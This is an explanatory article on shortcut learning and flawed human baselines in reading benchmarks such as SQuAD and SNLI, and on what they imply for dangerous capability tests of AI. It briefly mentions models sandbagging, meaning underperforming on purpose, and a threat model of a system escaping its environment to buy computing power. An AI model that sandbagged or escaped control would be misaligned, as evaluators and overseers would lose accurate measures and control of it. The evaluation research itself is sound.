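# What shortcuts in reading comprehension benchmarks teach about testing AI for dangerous capabilities

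## What these tests measure and how a score can mislead

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) traces the data-driven approach to machine reading back to 1999, when one group collected 600 reading questions written for third to sixth graders. By the mid-2010s some collections had hundreds of thousands of items, and in January 2018 two systems scored above the human mark on one of the best known. Dangerous capability evaluations are a newer kind of test. They check whether an AI system could do, or help someone do, something that causes severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a power company's network. The two kinds of test have little subject matter in common, but in both, researchers use a score on a limited set of tasks to infer an ability that nobody can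 observe directly.

### Two tests of reading

In extractive reading comprehension, the system receives a passage and a question and must mark the span of the passage that answers the question. Suppose the passage reads, "The light at Carrow Point failed in 1911, when a storm cracked its lens. Ida Moss, the keeper, burned driftwood on the rocks until spring." The right answer to the question "In what year did the lighthouse go dark?" is the span "1911".

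The Stanford Question Answering Dataset, or SQuAD, contains 107,785 such questions on 536 Wikipedia articles. Paid online workers wrote up to five per paragraph, at a suggested pace of four minutes a paragraph. The instructions urged them to ask hard questions in their own words, and the web form blocked copying and pasting from the text.

An answer that partly overlaps the reference answer gets partial credit. Suppose the question is "What put the light out?", the reference answer is "storm cracked its lens", and the system marks only "storm". Everything it marked is right, so its precision *P* is 1. It marked one of the four reference words, so its recall *R* is 0.25. The F1 score combines the two as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which is 0.4 here. The benchmark score is the average F1 over all questions.

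The human baseline, which is the score people get on the same test, depends on who took the test and how their answers were scored. *NewsQA* (2016), which introduced a rival dataset, gives two human F1 figures for SQuAD: 0.905 from SQuAD's creators and 0.807 by a different method. The best published system at the time scored 0.778, so it was either almost thirteen points behind people or about three, depending only on which human figure is used.

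In natural language inference, a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must decide whether the premise implies the hypothesis (usually labeled "entailment"), contradicts it ("contradiction") or leaves it open ("neutral"). For example, the premise "The ferry left an hour late because of fog" implies "Bad weather delayed a boat", contradicts "The ferry sailed ahead of schedule", and leaves open "Several passengers missed their trains."

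Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, built the first very large collection of this kind. The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) has 570,152 sentence pairs. About 2,500 online workers saw the caption of a photograph, without the photograph, and wrote three new captions for it: one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely false. Because every worker wrote all three, the labels are balanced, and random guessing gets about a third right. For roughly a tenth of the pairs, the researchers collected four more labels and used the one that at least three of the five people chose. Individual labels matched that majority label 89.0% of the time. This method inflates people's scores, because each annotator's own label counted toward the majority.

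### Tests for dangerous capabilities

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), an early and influential paper in the newer field, distinguishes what a model is able to do from its propensity, meaning whether it tends to use that ability for harm. Dangerous capability evaluations test the ability. Shevlane and colleagues' rule of thumb is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues the wrong goals. Extreme harm means, for example, tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Their list of nine capabilities includes political strategy and building new AI systems. Three domains matter most here: biological weapons, cyberattack, and autonomy, which is the ability to pursue long tasks unaided. An extreme form of autonomy is what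 they call self-proliferation, in which a system escapes its environment, earns money and buys computing power to run more AI systems.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes the test formats in use, which differ a good deal in cost and realism. The cheapest is a set of questions that a computer can mark, often multiple choice. LAB-Bench, a test of biology research skills, has more than 2,400 of these, and the Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about laboratory scenarios, written by virologists with doctoral-level training. Other automated tests have the model act as an agent, using tools over many steps inside a sandbox, a computer environment with restricted access to the outside world. Hacking tests of this sort often borrow the capture-the-flag exercise from security training, in which the player must get past a defence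 to find a hidden piece of text. Experts may also probe a model by hand, playing an attacker.

The most expensive format is a trial with people. One group works with the model, a control group works without it, and the difference between their results is the uplift. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, defines material uplift as the gain over what an adversary could achieve with other public resources, such as internet search. A model may therefore answer every question correctly and still provide no uplift, if a search engine would have worked as well.

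These scores also depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into prompts, tools or extra training to get a model's best performance. The number of attempts alone can determine the result. Zhang asks whether five tries or a hundred better reflect the time and money of a real attacker. If a model solves a task with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For *p* = 0.03, that is 14% with five attempts and 95% with a hundred. But an attacker benefits from the hundred tries only if they can tell a working exploit from a broken one.

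Scores can also understate a model's ability. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own chemical and biological tests, records that two models sometimes gave multiple-choice answers in the wrong format. The testers attributed this to the evaluation format and used a language model to extract the intended answers before scoring. Without that step, a correct answer could have been marked wrong. Models can also sandbag, which means performing below their ability on a test. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that researchers have observed this in experiments.

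### From a score to a claim

Suppose a model gets 90% on a multiple-choice virology test. The weakest claim this could support is that the model does well on these questions. A stronger claim is that it has the general skill of working out why a virology experiment went wrong, including experiments that no question describes. The claim that worries governments is stronger still. It is that, with the model's help, someone who could not have made a pathogen before now can. Moving from each claim to the next requires evidence that the score alone does not provide.

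A model with access to a test's answers does well on the items, but its score is nearly worthless even as a guide to how it would do on fresh ones. This access is called contamination. Most definitions, including the one in Bengio and colleagues' glossary, concern answers that a model saw in training, but an agent with a web browser can also look them up during the test.

Inferring a skill from answers to test items depends on construct validity, the degree to which a score reflects the ability it is said to measure. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl gave the idea its modern form in 1955 for traits, such as personality, that cannot be measured directly. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) applies it to AI, where the hidden trait, or construct, is a capability. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns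 (2025) argues that users care far more about whether a system can do mathematics than about its score on a mathematics benchmark.

Test makers have often not justified this step. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), the review found that more than half used a contested definition of what they were meant to measure, or none at all, and slightly less than half came with no reported argument or evidence that they measured it. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) adds that, in the same review, only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A benchmark without a reported justification may still be valid, but someone reading its score has no way to tell.

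Two benchmarks that both measure reasoning should rank models more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that rankings agreed as strongly between benchmarks with different labels as between benchmarks with the same label. One interpretation is that the labels carry little information about what the benchmarks measure. Kearns's work suggests another, that models may get better at most things together. Model size predicts performance so strongly that statistical estimates of separate skills tend to end up estimating size instead. Under either interpretation, a high score on a virology benchmark is weaker evidence of skill in virology specifically than the benchmark's name implies.

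The top step is harder still because nobody can responsibly run the decisive experiment, such as asking volunteers to make a dangerous virus to see whether a chatbot helps. Trials instead use a proxy task, which is harmless but resembles the dangerous one. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) calls the difference between the proxy and the real task a critical validity gap. It proposes describing each task with a list of numbers, one for each relevant characteristic, and computing how similar the two lists are. This method is still a sketch, and someone would have to decide which characteristics matter. Scores can also mislead in ordinary use. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which language models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models.

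### Why a held-out test set misses a shortcut

A shortcut is a way of getting the right answer without using the ability the test is meant to measure. The lighthouse question has a shortcut because its passage contains only one year. A program that responds to "what year" by returning that year will be correct without understanding what happened to the lamp.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give the general account of the problem in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers broke the link between shape and position, it fell to random guessing because it had learned where the objects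 were and nothing useful about their shape.

The standard safeguard against false success in machine learning is to train a system on one part of the data and score it on another part that it has never seen. This catches memorisation, because a system that has only stored the training answers will fail on new questions. It could not catch the star-and-moon network, because the held-out pictures came from the same source as the training pictures and had the same flaw. In both sets, position, shape and even the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) each separated the two classes, so a score on the held-out pictures could not show which of these the network was using.

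An accidental cue might point to the right answer in 80% of a large pool of items. If researchers split the pool at random into training and test sets, the cue will point to the right answer in about 80% of the items in each set, and a system that follows only the cue will score about 80% on both. A larger test set would only measure that 80% more precisely, because a random split makes the test a fair sample of the pool, including its flaws.

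Both reading datasets split a single collection of examples into training, development and test sets. Rajpurkar and colleagues assigned their articles at random, 80% to training and 10% each to development and testing. Bowman and colleagues kept each photo caption in only one part of SNLI, so a system could not benefit from having seen a test premise in training. But the same crowd of workers, following the same instructions, wrote the hypotheses in every part, so separating the captions did not remove the workers' writing habits from the test set.

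A test can expose a shortcut if its items differ systematically from the training data, so that the cue no longer predicts the right answer. Geirhos and colleagues call for such tests as standard practice and ask that each have a well-defined intended solution. That condition matters because, as they concede, which solution counts as intended depends on who is judging. Matching words in a question to words in a passage is a shortcut if the aim is to measure understanding, but human readers also do it all the time. Geirhos and colleagues advise against crediting a system with a higher ability when a shortcut would explain the result equally well, though they do not conclude that neural networks are incapable of such abilities.

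They draw a parallel with schools that is relevant to the biology tests. A student who learns a chapter by rote can outscore one who has tried to understand it. Education research has found that this kind of surface learning helps on typical multiple-choice exams but usually fails on essays. Bengio and colleagues similarly argue that multiple-choice AI benchmarks often let models reach the answer by shortcuts, which inflates their scores.

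Reading comprehension benchmarks are an imperfect parallel for dangerous-capability tests. The reading systems of the 2010s were trained on thousands of items from the same pool as their test questions. A current general-purpose model may never have trained on any items from a given virology test, in which case it cannot have learned that test's quirks. It could still benefit from habits that exam writers share, or from answers that have leaked onto the web. Tests that place an agent in a sandbox also differ in format, since the agent's task is nothing like answering a question about a passage.

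AI companies now base important safety decisions on these scores. Zhang counted twelve AI developers with published safety policies in April 2026, and nearly all the policies set thresholds for weapons and hacking capabilities. If a model scores above a threshold, the company promises to strengthen safeguards or hold the model back. A shortcut could raise a model's score above the threshold even if the model lacks the capability, and poor elicitation could leave a capable model's score below it. How much, then, should the record of the reading tests change our trust in dangerous capability scores?

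## The 2018 claim that machines read as well as people

The best-known claim in that record dates from January 2018, when Microsoft and the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba each submitted a system to the public leaderboard for SQuAD, the Wikipedia reading test. Microsoft's system marked exactly the right words for 82.650% of the questions and Alibaba's for 82.440%. The human figure on the leaderboard was 82.304%. Within two weeks, news outlets were reporting that computers could read better than people.

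### Exact match and F1

Rajpurkar and colleagues drew SQuAD's articles at random from the 10,000 highest-ranked pages of English Wikipedia. The worker who wrote a question also marked its answer in the paragraph. For the development and test sets, at least two more workers marked the shortest span that answered each question, so each question in those sets has three or more reference answers. The leaderboard used a revised release, version 1.1.

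Exact match gives a system one point if its span is identical to any of the reference answers, and zero otherwise. It ignores punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". F1, the partial-credit score, also uses whichever reference answer fits best. Rajpurkar and colleagues mention a case in which one person marked "monsoon trough" and another marked "movement of the monsoon trough". If the longer phrase were the only reference answer and a reader marked the shorter one, exact match would be 0. The reader would have marked two of the reference answer's four words (not counting "the") and no others, so precision would be 1, recall 0.5 and F1 0.67. If "monsoon trough" were also a reference answer, both scores would be 1.

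The companies' claims rested on exact match. Wang, Yan and Wu (2018), in *Multi-Granularity Hierarchical Attention Fusion Networks for Reading Comprehension and Question Answering*, described Alibaba's system and listed both metrics as they stood on 12 January:

| | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 82.6 | 88.5 |
| Alibaba | 82.4 | 88.6 |
| Human figure | 82.3 | 91.2 |

People were still ahead by more than two and a half points on F1. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), no system passed them on that metric until September 2018.

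The metrics disagree because people and systems made different kinds of mistakes. An exact match always has an F1 of 1, so the average F1 on the other answers is (F1 − EM)/(1 − EM), where F1 and EM are the overall F1 and exact-match scores. That average is 0.50 for people and 0.34 and 0.35 for the two systems. When people missed the exact wording, they tended to mark a good part of the right phrase, while the systems more often marked something else.

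The leads on exact match were also tiny. The test set had 9,533 questions (Miller, Krauth and colleagues, 2020, *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*), so Microsoft led by about 33 questions and Alibaba by 13. A different sample of similar questions could easily have moved each score by 0.4 points, more than either lead.

### Where the human figure came from

To calculate the human score, Rajpurkar and colleagues took the second of the crowd workers' reference answers to each question and scored it against the others. The workers needed at least 1,000 completed tasks and a 97% approval rate, but the job did not encourage care. The suggested pace was five questions every two minutes at $9 an hour, or 24 seconds and six cents an answer.

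Rajpurkar and colleagues noted that most mismatches between workers' answers concerned inessential words, not substance. But a sensible answer could still score zero. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, gives an example in its review of the news coverage, *Are computers getting better than humans at reading?* (2018). Asked about the home of the Scottish Parliament, one worker answered "Edinburgh" and two answered "Scottish Parliament building".

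The scoring put people at a disadvantage on questions like this. A system could match any of the three reference answers, but the human answer being scored was one of those three, so it could match only the other two. The system had also trained on tens of thousands of answers from the same crowd workers, so it could learn how much of a phrase they usually marked, while the workers got no feedback.

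An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a question has two equally good answers, a short one that 70% of workers mark and a long one that 30% mark. A system that always marks the short one will match at least one of three reference answers with probability 1 − 0.3³, or 97%. A worker who marks the short one 70% of the time will match at least one of two other workers' answers with probability 0.7 × (1 − 0.3²) + 0.3 × (1 − 0.7²), or 79%. The system is 18 points ahead even if both understood the passage perfectly. About six of those points come from the extra reference answer and twelve from always marking the more common answer.

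Most SQuAD questions are less ambiguous than that, so the real effect was smaller. Miller and colleagues give a better idea of its size, because some of them took the test themselves. Each first answered 500 practice questions from the training set and compared the results with the reference answers. They then answered about 1,000 questions from the development set, using the same web form as the crowd workers. Their average F1 was 95.1, against 90.5 for the crowd on that set. Some of the gain may come from the scoring, since no reference answer had to be set aside to serve as the human response. The systems of January 2018 scored six or seven points below these practised readers.

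### What the companies, the press and the critics said

*Alibaba AI Model Tops Humans in Reading Comprehension*, an announcement on Alibaba's news site Alizila, described a model "topping humans for the first time" in one of the hardest tests of its kind, and specified that the comparison was on exact match. Microsoft described its result as human parity. In their technical paper, Wang and colleagues more modestly counted themselves among the first to pass the human exact-match score.

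Much of the coverage left out these details. *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (Fortune, 2018), a Bloomberg story, reported that Alibaba's model had answered a quiz of more than 100,000 questions. That is the size of the whole dataset, most of which is training questions. The Next Web quoted Newsweek's version, "AI can read better than humans", and called it perhaps a little hyperbolic. *AI can read! Tech firms race to smarten up thinking machines* (O'Brien, 2018) was more careful and quoted the view that computers were still "a long way" from reading general text as people do.

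Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of deep learning, complained on the day of the Bloomberg story that the test showed only that machines could highlight relevant passages. Full Fact quoted Percy Liang, one of SQuAD's creators, as saying that "even elementary school reading comprehensions are harder". Yoav Goldberg, a language researcher at Bar-Ilan University, explained that the human evaluation was done "to assess the quality of the dataset, not the humans' abilities".

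Liang also described how a system might answer questions without much understanding. Asked when someone was born, it could spot the word "when" and look for dates in the passage. That August, researchers published two studies that tested whether systems could answer questions using shortcuts like this.

### Taking away the question or the passage

A partial-input baseline is the score a system gets when researchers withhold part of a test item that the system should need. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, measured such baselines for five reading datasets. In the question-only version, they replaced the passage with random words and scattered the candidate answers among them. In the passage-only version, they kept the passage and answer but replaced the question with a random one. They then trained existing systems on the altered data.

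Three of the datasets use fill-in-the-blank questions. The Children's Book Test gives 20 sentences of a story and removes a word from the next one, with ten candidates to choose from. Who-did-What removes a person's name from the opening of a news article and supplies another article on the same events. The CNN dataset removes a name from a summary of a news story, and it replaces all the names with codes so that general knowledge about famous people would not help. The scores below are percentages of correct answers, except SQuAD's, which are F1 scores.

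| Dataset | Question and passage | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test, names | 74.9 | 50.6 | 40.8 |
| Children's Book Test, common nouns | 70.7 | 54.0 | 36.7 |
| Children's Book Test, verbs | 52.5 | 55.7 | 36.0 |
| Children's Book Test, prepositions | 55.2 | 56.9 | 30.1 |
| Who-did-What | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
| CNN | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
| SQuAD | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |

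For verbs and prepositions, where Kaushik and Lipton used a weaker system, including the story slightly lowered the score. On Who-did-What, a system that never saw the real question scored 52.2%, compared with around 30% for guessing among the candidates. The fifth dataset, bAbI, consists of 20 artificial reasoning tasks, and a system given only the passage scored more than 50% on 14 of them.

SQuAD held up far better than the others, and Kaushik and Lipton praised its design, but its format partly explains the result. When a test offers ten options, a system can pick the most likely one without reading the story. A SQuAD system has to find a span of text, and in the question-only version the right span lay among random words and the answers to other questions. The low scores show that the system needed both the question and the passage, but not how much of each it used.

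In *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?*, Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018) ran a test closer to Liang's example, keeping the passage intact but shortening the question. The system they tested, an older one called BiDAF, had an F1 of 77.2 on complete SQuAD questions. Its score fell to 44.6 when it was given only the first four words of each question, 25.0 with two words, and 14.9 with one. The first two words, such as "When did", were enough for it to earn at least half credit on 22% of the questions.

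Sugawara and colleagues also looked for the sentence in each passage that shared the most words with the question. That sentence contained the right answer for 76% of questions. BiDAF's F1 was 80.6 on those questions and 66.4 on the rest. When they deleted everything except the matching sentence, the score on the first group rose to 82.8, so the system did not need the rest of the passage for those questions.

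Sugawara and colleagues labeled a question hard if BiDAF scored zero when given only the question's first two words and the answer lay outside the sentence that best matched the question. Only 15.7% of SQuAD questions met both conditions. BiDAF's F1 was 45.2 on these and must have been about 83 on the others. The researchers then read 30 questions from each group to see what skills they required. Matching words was enough to answer 59% of the valid easy questions and 22% of the valid hard ones.

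The fall from 83 to 45 somewhat overstates the problem. Some questions were classed as hard because BiDAF had already failed on a shortened version of them, so the selection guarantees part of the drop. Ambiguous questions were also more common in the hard sample, at 13% compared with 3% in the easy one. Sugawara and colleagues did not measure how well people do on the hard questions. They advised against simply discarding the easy ones, since that could introduce new biases.

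Neither study tested the systems that Microsoft and Alibaba submitted, which scored about eleven F1 points higher than BiDAF. Those systems may have handled hard questions much better, but the leaderboard could not show whether they did. If easy questions make up 84.3% of the test, a system that gets all of them right needs an F1 of only 27 on the hard ones to reach 88.5 overall.

### The same trouble in later benchmarks

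Other language benchmarks had human baselines as unreliable as SQuAD's. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, examined SQuAD and SuperGLUE, a collection of ten language-understanding tasks. The best systems beat the human baseline on six of the ten. But on almost every task, the systems answered the full test set, while people answered only a sample, often just 100 questions.

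On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the best system scored 92.4 and people scored 89.0. The human score came from a sample of about 100 questions, 3% of the test, so its standard error is about three points, nearly as large as the system's lead.

Pay ranged from $3.60 an hour on one task to $23.75 on others, and some dataset makers did not disclose it. Declerck and colleagues also found errors in the answer keys. One question, about what changes an object's motion, lists "Mass of the object" as a correct answer and "The object's mass" as an incorrect one. A person who treats the two phrases alike will get one of them wrong, but a system might get both right if it has learned an accidental pattern in the training data that predicts the key.

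Some of the choices favored people. For most SuperGLUE tasks, the human answer was the majority vote of several workers, which is usually more accurate than one worker's answer. SQuAD 2.0, a later version that includes unanswerable questions, also used voting. Declerck and colleagues concluded that there was no real evidence of superhuman performance, but that the same flaws made it impossible to claim that people were still better.

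### How much was the yardstick and how much the system

For SQuAD 1.1 there is enough evidence to say more. The date at which systems caught up with people depends heavily on which human figure one uses:

| Human figure | Score | When systems reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers, exact match, in the original 2016 paper | 77.0 | 2017 |
| Crowd workers, exact match, on the leaderboard | 82.3 | January 2018 |
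| Crowd workers, F1, on the leaderboard | 91.2 | September 2018 |
| Practised readers, F1 | 95.1 | 2019 |

The first figure is for an earlier release of the data, which makes that comparison approximate. XLNet matched the practised readers, with an F1 of 95.1.

The parity of January 2018 was therefore mostly a result of how the benchmark compared systems with people. The systems led on one of two metrics, by a few dozen questions, against people who had 24 seconds per answer and no chance to learn what style of answer the benchmark expected. The systems' improvement did not depend on the human baseline. F1 rose from 51.0 for Rajpurkar and colleagues' first system in 2016 to 88.5.

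The high scores also did not come merely from developers tuning their systems to a familiar test. Miller and colleagues used SQuAD's original method to make a new set of Wikipedia questions and tested over 100 leaderboard systems on it. The systems' scores dropped slightly, but the practised readers' scores dropped by as much as XLNet's. The team also collected questions on newspaper articles, Reddit posts and Amazon product reviews. Systems that scored higher on SQuAD also scored higher on these questions. Each extra point on SQuAD went with about 1.4 extra points on the Amazon questions.

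But systems that matched people's scores on SQuAD did worse than people on other text. On the Amazon reviews, the practised readers' score fell from 95.1 to 92.1, while XLNet's fell to 81.7. The score of one of the systems just below Microsoft's and Alibaba's on the January 2018 leaderboard fell from 85.9 to 69.2. Relying on cues that work in encyclopedia prose but fail in product reviews would produce this pattern, but the evidence that the systems did so is indirect. Miller and colleagues found that differences in the types of answer and the difficulty of reasoning the new questions required accounted for little of the drop.

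Nobody had designed these questions to mislead a machine. When Wang and colleagues tested Alibaba's system on passages with a misleading sentence added, its F1 score was 54.8.

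## Adding misleading sentences to the reading test

Robin Jia and Percy Liang published *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* in July 2017, six months before the headlines about human parity. They suspected that systems were choosing whichever phrase looked most related to the question, without checking that it answered the question. To test this, they added to each passage a sentence that resembled the question but did not answer it.

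### Building a misleading sentence

Their main method, AddSent, has four steps. Take the lighthouse passage again: "The light at Carrow Point failed in 1911, when a storm cracked its lens. Ida Moss, the keeper, burned driftwood on the rocks until spring." Suppose the question is "Who was the keeper at Carrow Point in 1911?" The answer is "Ida Moss".

1. A program changes the question so that it is about something else. It swaps names and numbers for similar ones, and nouns and adjectives for their opposites where it can. The result might be "Who was the keeper at Barrow Point in 1912?"
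2. The program picks a wrong answer of the right type. Jia and Liang defined 26 types and gave each a stock answer. For people, it was "Jeff Dean".
3. About 50 handwritten rules turn the altered question and the wrong answer into a statement: "Jeff Dean was the keeper at Barrow Point in 1912."
4. Five crowd workers separately correct the grammar. Three more reject any version that is still ungrammatical or that conflicts with the right answer.

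The program then adds a surviving sentence to the end of the passage. Ida Moss is still the only right answer, because the new sentence is about another lighthouse in another year. But it repeats most of the question's words in the same order, while the original passage never mentions the keeper and Carrow Point in one sentence, so a system that matches words will tend to answer Jeff Dean.

Step 4 can leave up to five versions of the sentence. AddSent tests the system on all of them and counts only its worst answer. A milder variant, AddOneSent, picks one version at random. A harsher one, AddAny, ignores grammar and produces gibberish tailored to a single system. It starts with ten random common words and replaces them one at a time with whichever word most lowers the system's expected score, choosing from the question's words and additional random ones.

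### What happened to the scores

Jia and Liang used 1,000 questions from SQuAD's development set. They developed the method on four systems, two of them versions of BiDAF, and then tried it on twelve other published systems. These are the average F1 scores:

| Added text | Systems tested | Systems, before | Systems, after | People, before | People, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AddOneSent | 16 | 75.4 | 46.6 | 92.6 | 89.2 |
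| AddSent | 16 | 75.4 | 36.4 | 92.6 | 79.5 |
| AddAny | 4 | 75.7 | 6.7 | not tested | not tested |

No system held up. The best of the sixteen scored 46.6 under AddSent.

People also lost 13 points under AddSent, mostly because of how it is scored. For each question, a different group of three workers answered each version of the passage, and only the worst result counted. If each group gets 4% of questions wrong for ordinary reasons, the chance that at least one of five groups gets a given question wrong is 1 − 0.96⁵, or 18%. Under AddOneSent, which gives a fairer comparison, people lost about three points and systems about 29.

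When a system changed from a right answer to a wrong one under AddSent, it chose words from the added sentence 96.6% of the time, compared with 27.3% for people. Jia and Liang read 100 of the added sentences that had led one system to a wrong answer and found just one that could count as answering the question, because the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic".

Systems were misled less often when the original passage repeated the question's wording, as would be expected if they were matching words. For one version of BiDAF, 41.5% of the questions it still got right shared four consecutive words with the passage, compared with 21.0% of those it now got wrong.

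Training BiDAF on altered passages raised its score under AddSent from 34.8 to 70.4, but it had apparently learned a new shortcut. It ignored the last sentence and rejected stock answers such as "Jeff Dean". When Jia and Liang moved the misleading sentence to the start of the passage and changed the stock answers, replacing "Jeff Dean" with "Charles Babbage", the retrained system scored 39.2.

The experiment shows that a system could score 75 or 80 on SQuAD while hardly checking whether a sentence was about the right person, place or year. The drop to 36.4 doesn't tell us how often these systems would fail in ordinary use, because few real passages end with a sentence that closely matches the reader's question but is about something else.

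### Questions without an answer

The original SQuAD did not require systems to check whether a passage answered the question, because every question had an answer in its passage. A system only had to find the most likely phrase. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, which combined the old questions with 53,775 new ones that their passages do not answer.

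Crowd workers wrote the new questions by hand. Each question had to be about something in the passage, and the passage had to contain a tempting wrong answer of the right type. For the lighthouse, a question might be "In what year did Carrow Point get a new lens?" The passage mentions a year and a lens but does not say when anyone replaced the lens. A system gets full credit for declining to answer and no credit for answering "1911".

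The best system did much worse when people wrote the unanswerable questions than when a program generated them. It scored 89.6 on a version of the data whose unanswerable questions came from a program like the one in AddSent, and 67.6 on the version with human-written ones, even though in both cases it had trained on the same kind of questions it was tested on.

On the official test set, that system scored 66.3, compared with 85.8 for the same design on the old SQuAD. Humans scored 89.5. Nearly half the test questions had no answer, so a program that always declined to answer would have scored 48.9. The best system's score was closer to that than to the human score.

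Systems closed the gap with humans in less than ten months. Stanford's leaderboard lists the first SQuAD 2.0 scores on 30 May 2018. On 20 March 2019, a system from the Chinese company iFLYTEK and the Harbin Institute of Technology passed the human mark on both exact match and F1. Its F1 lead was only 0.02 points, or about two questions out of 8,862, but other systems soon had much larger leads. Systems had taken 25 months to pass the human mark on the old SQuAD, according to the AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021).

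Much of the rise came from BERT, a Google language model trained on a large body of general text and then tuned for particular tasks. The best score on the leaderboard in September 2018 was 77.1, and BERT scored 83.1 in November. The system that passed the human mark was built on BERT. Since BERT was not designed for this test, its success probably reflects a general improvement in handling language. But the systems also trained on more than 43,000 unanswerable questions from the same pool of workers, and may have learned habits in how those workers wrote them.

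The overall score also hid how well the winning system handled unanswerable questions, which were the new part of the test. Yiming Cui, a researcher on the winning team, acknowledged in Synced's *iFLYTEK & HIT Reading Comprehension Model Betters Humans, Tops SQuAD2.0 Leaderboard* (2019) that the system was less accurate on these questions than on answerable ones.

### Writing questions against a live model

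If a fixed test stops being useful after ten months, one remedy is to keep writing new items and use the best current model to check which are hard enough. This produces an adversarial set, which consists of test items that people wrote or selected because existing models get them wrong.

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) did this for natural language inference. A crowd worker saw a short passage and a target label, such as "contradiction", and wrote a hypothesis to fit. The worker immediately saw the model's probabilities for the three labels. If the model chose the target label, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. If it chose a different label, two other people checked the worker's label, and a third settled any disagreement. Only examples that fooled the model and passed this check could enter the test set.

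One passage in the collection is a news item about a goose that ran onto a rugby field while the crowd chanted its name. The worker wrote that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. That follows from the passage, but the model answered "neutral".

After each round, the researchers trained a stronger model, partly on the new examples, and workers tried to fool that one. The first target was BERT. The next two were groups of models based on RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT. The program picked one model from the group at random for each turn so that workers could not exploit the quirks of a single model. The third round added news, fiction, court transcripts and how-to articles to the Wikipedia passages.

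| Round | Target | Attempts that produced a confirmed mistake | Average tries per passage | RoBERTa's accuracy after training on all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | 18.3% | 3.4 | 73.8% |
| 2 | RoBERTa | 8.1% | 6.4 | 48.9% |
| 3 | RoBERTa, retrained | 8.6% | 6.4 | 44.4% |

Guessing would score 33%. The RoBERTa model in the last column got 92.6% on SNLI, the older inference test.

Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to SQuAD-style questions in *Beat the AI*. They ran three experiments in parallel rather than in successive rounds, with the same instructions but a different target model in each: BiDAF, BERT or RoBERTa, all trained on SQuAD. Workers saw a passage, wrote a question and marked the answer. They beat the model if its answer had an F1 score of 40 or less against theirs, so "New York City" still counted as correct when the worker had marked "New York".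 The researchers then gave each test question to three other people and dropped it if none of them could find the answer.

Afterwards they trained fresh copies of all three models on SQuAD and tested them on each set. The scores are F1:

| Target when people wrote the questions | Attempts that beat the target | People | BiDAF | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 59.4% | 78.5 | 21.3 | 60.5 | 64.3 |
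| BERT | 47.1% | 76.9 | 17.3 | 35.9 | 43.5 |
| RoBERTa | 44.0% | 73.7 | 16.8 | 28.9 | 26.7 |

When workers wrote questions to fool stronger models, the questions were also harder for people. This was partly real difficulty, since the questions relied less on copied wording and more on combining facts. Ambiguity may also have contributed, because a worker who cannot fool a model with a fair question may write one with two defensible answers. Bartolo and colleagues acknowledge that real difficulty and ambiguity are hard to separate.

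Question sets written to defeat weak models also quickly became easier for stronger ones. After training on SQuAD and all three new collections, RoBERTa scored 74.1 on the questions written to defeat BiDAF, about four points below the human score.

### Does such a test measure ability?

Samuel Bowman, who had led the work on SNLI, and George Dahl of Google thought this approach was a mistake. In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021), they argue that collecting examples on which current models fail is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. Their main objection is that such a set measures the weaknesses of the model it was built against, so another model can do well on it just because it is different, even if it is no better.

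Suppose models A and B each answer 90% of a large pool of questions correctly and make their mistakes independently. On a test made only of A's mistakes, A scores zero and B scores 90%. A third model that answers only 80% of the pool correctly, also with independent mistakes, scores 80% and looks far better than A. If B shared half of A's mistakes, it would score 50% on the test, even with the same 90% accuracy on the pool.

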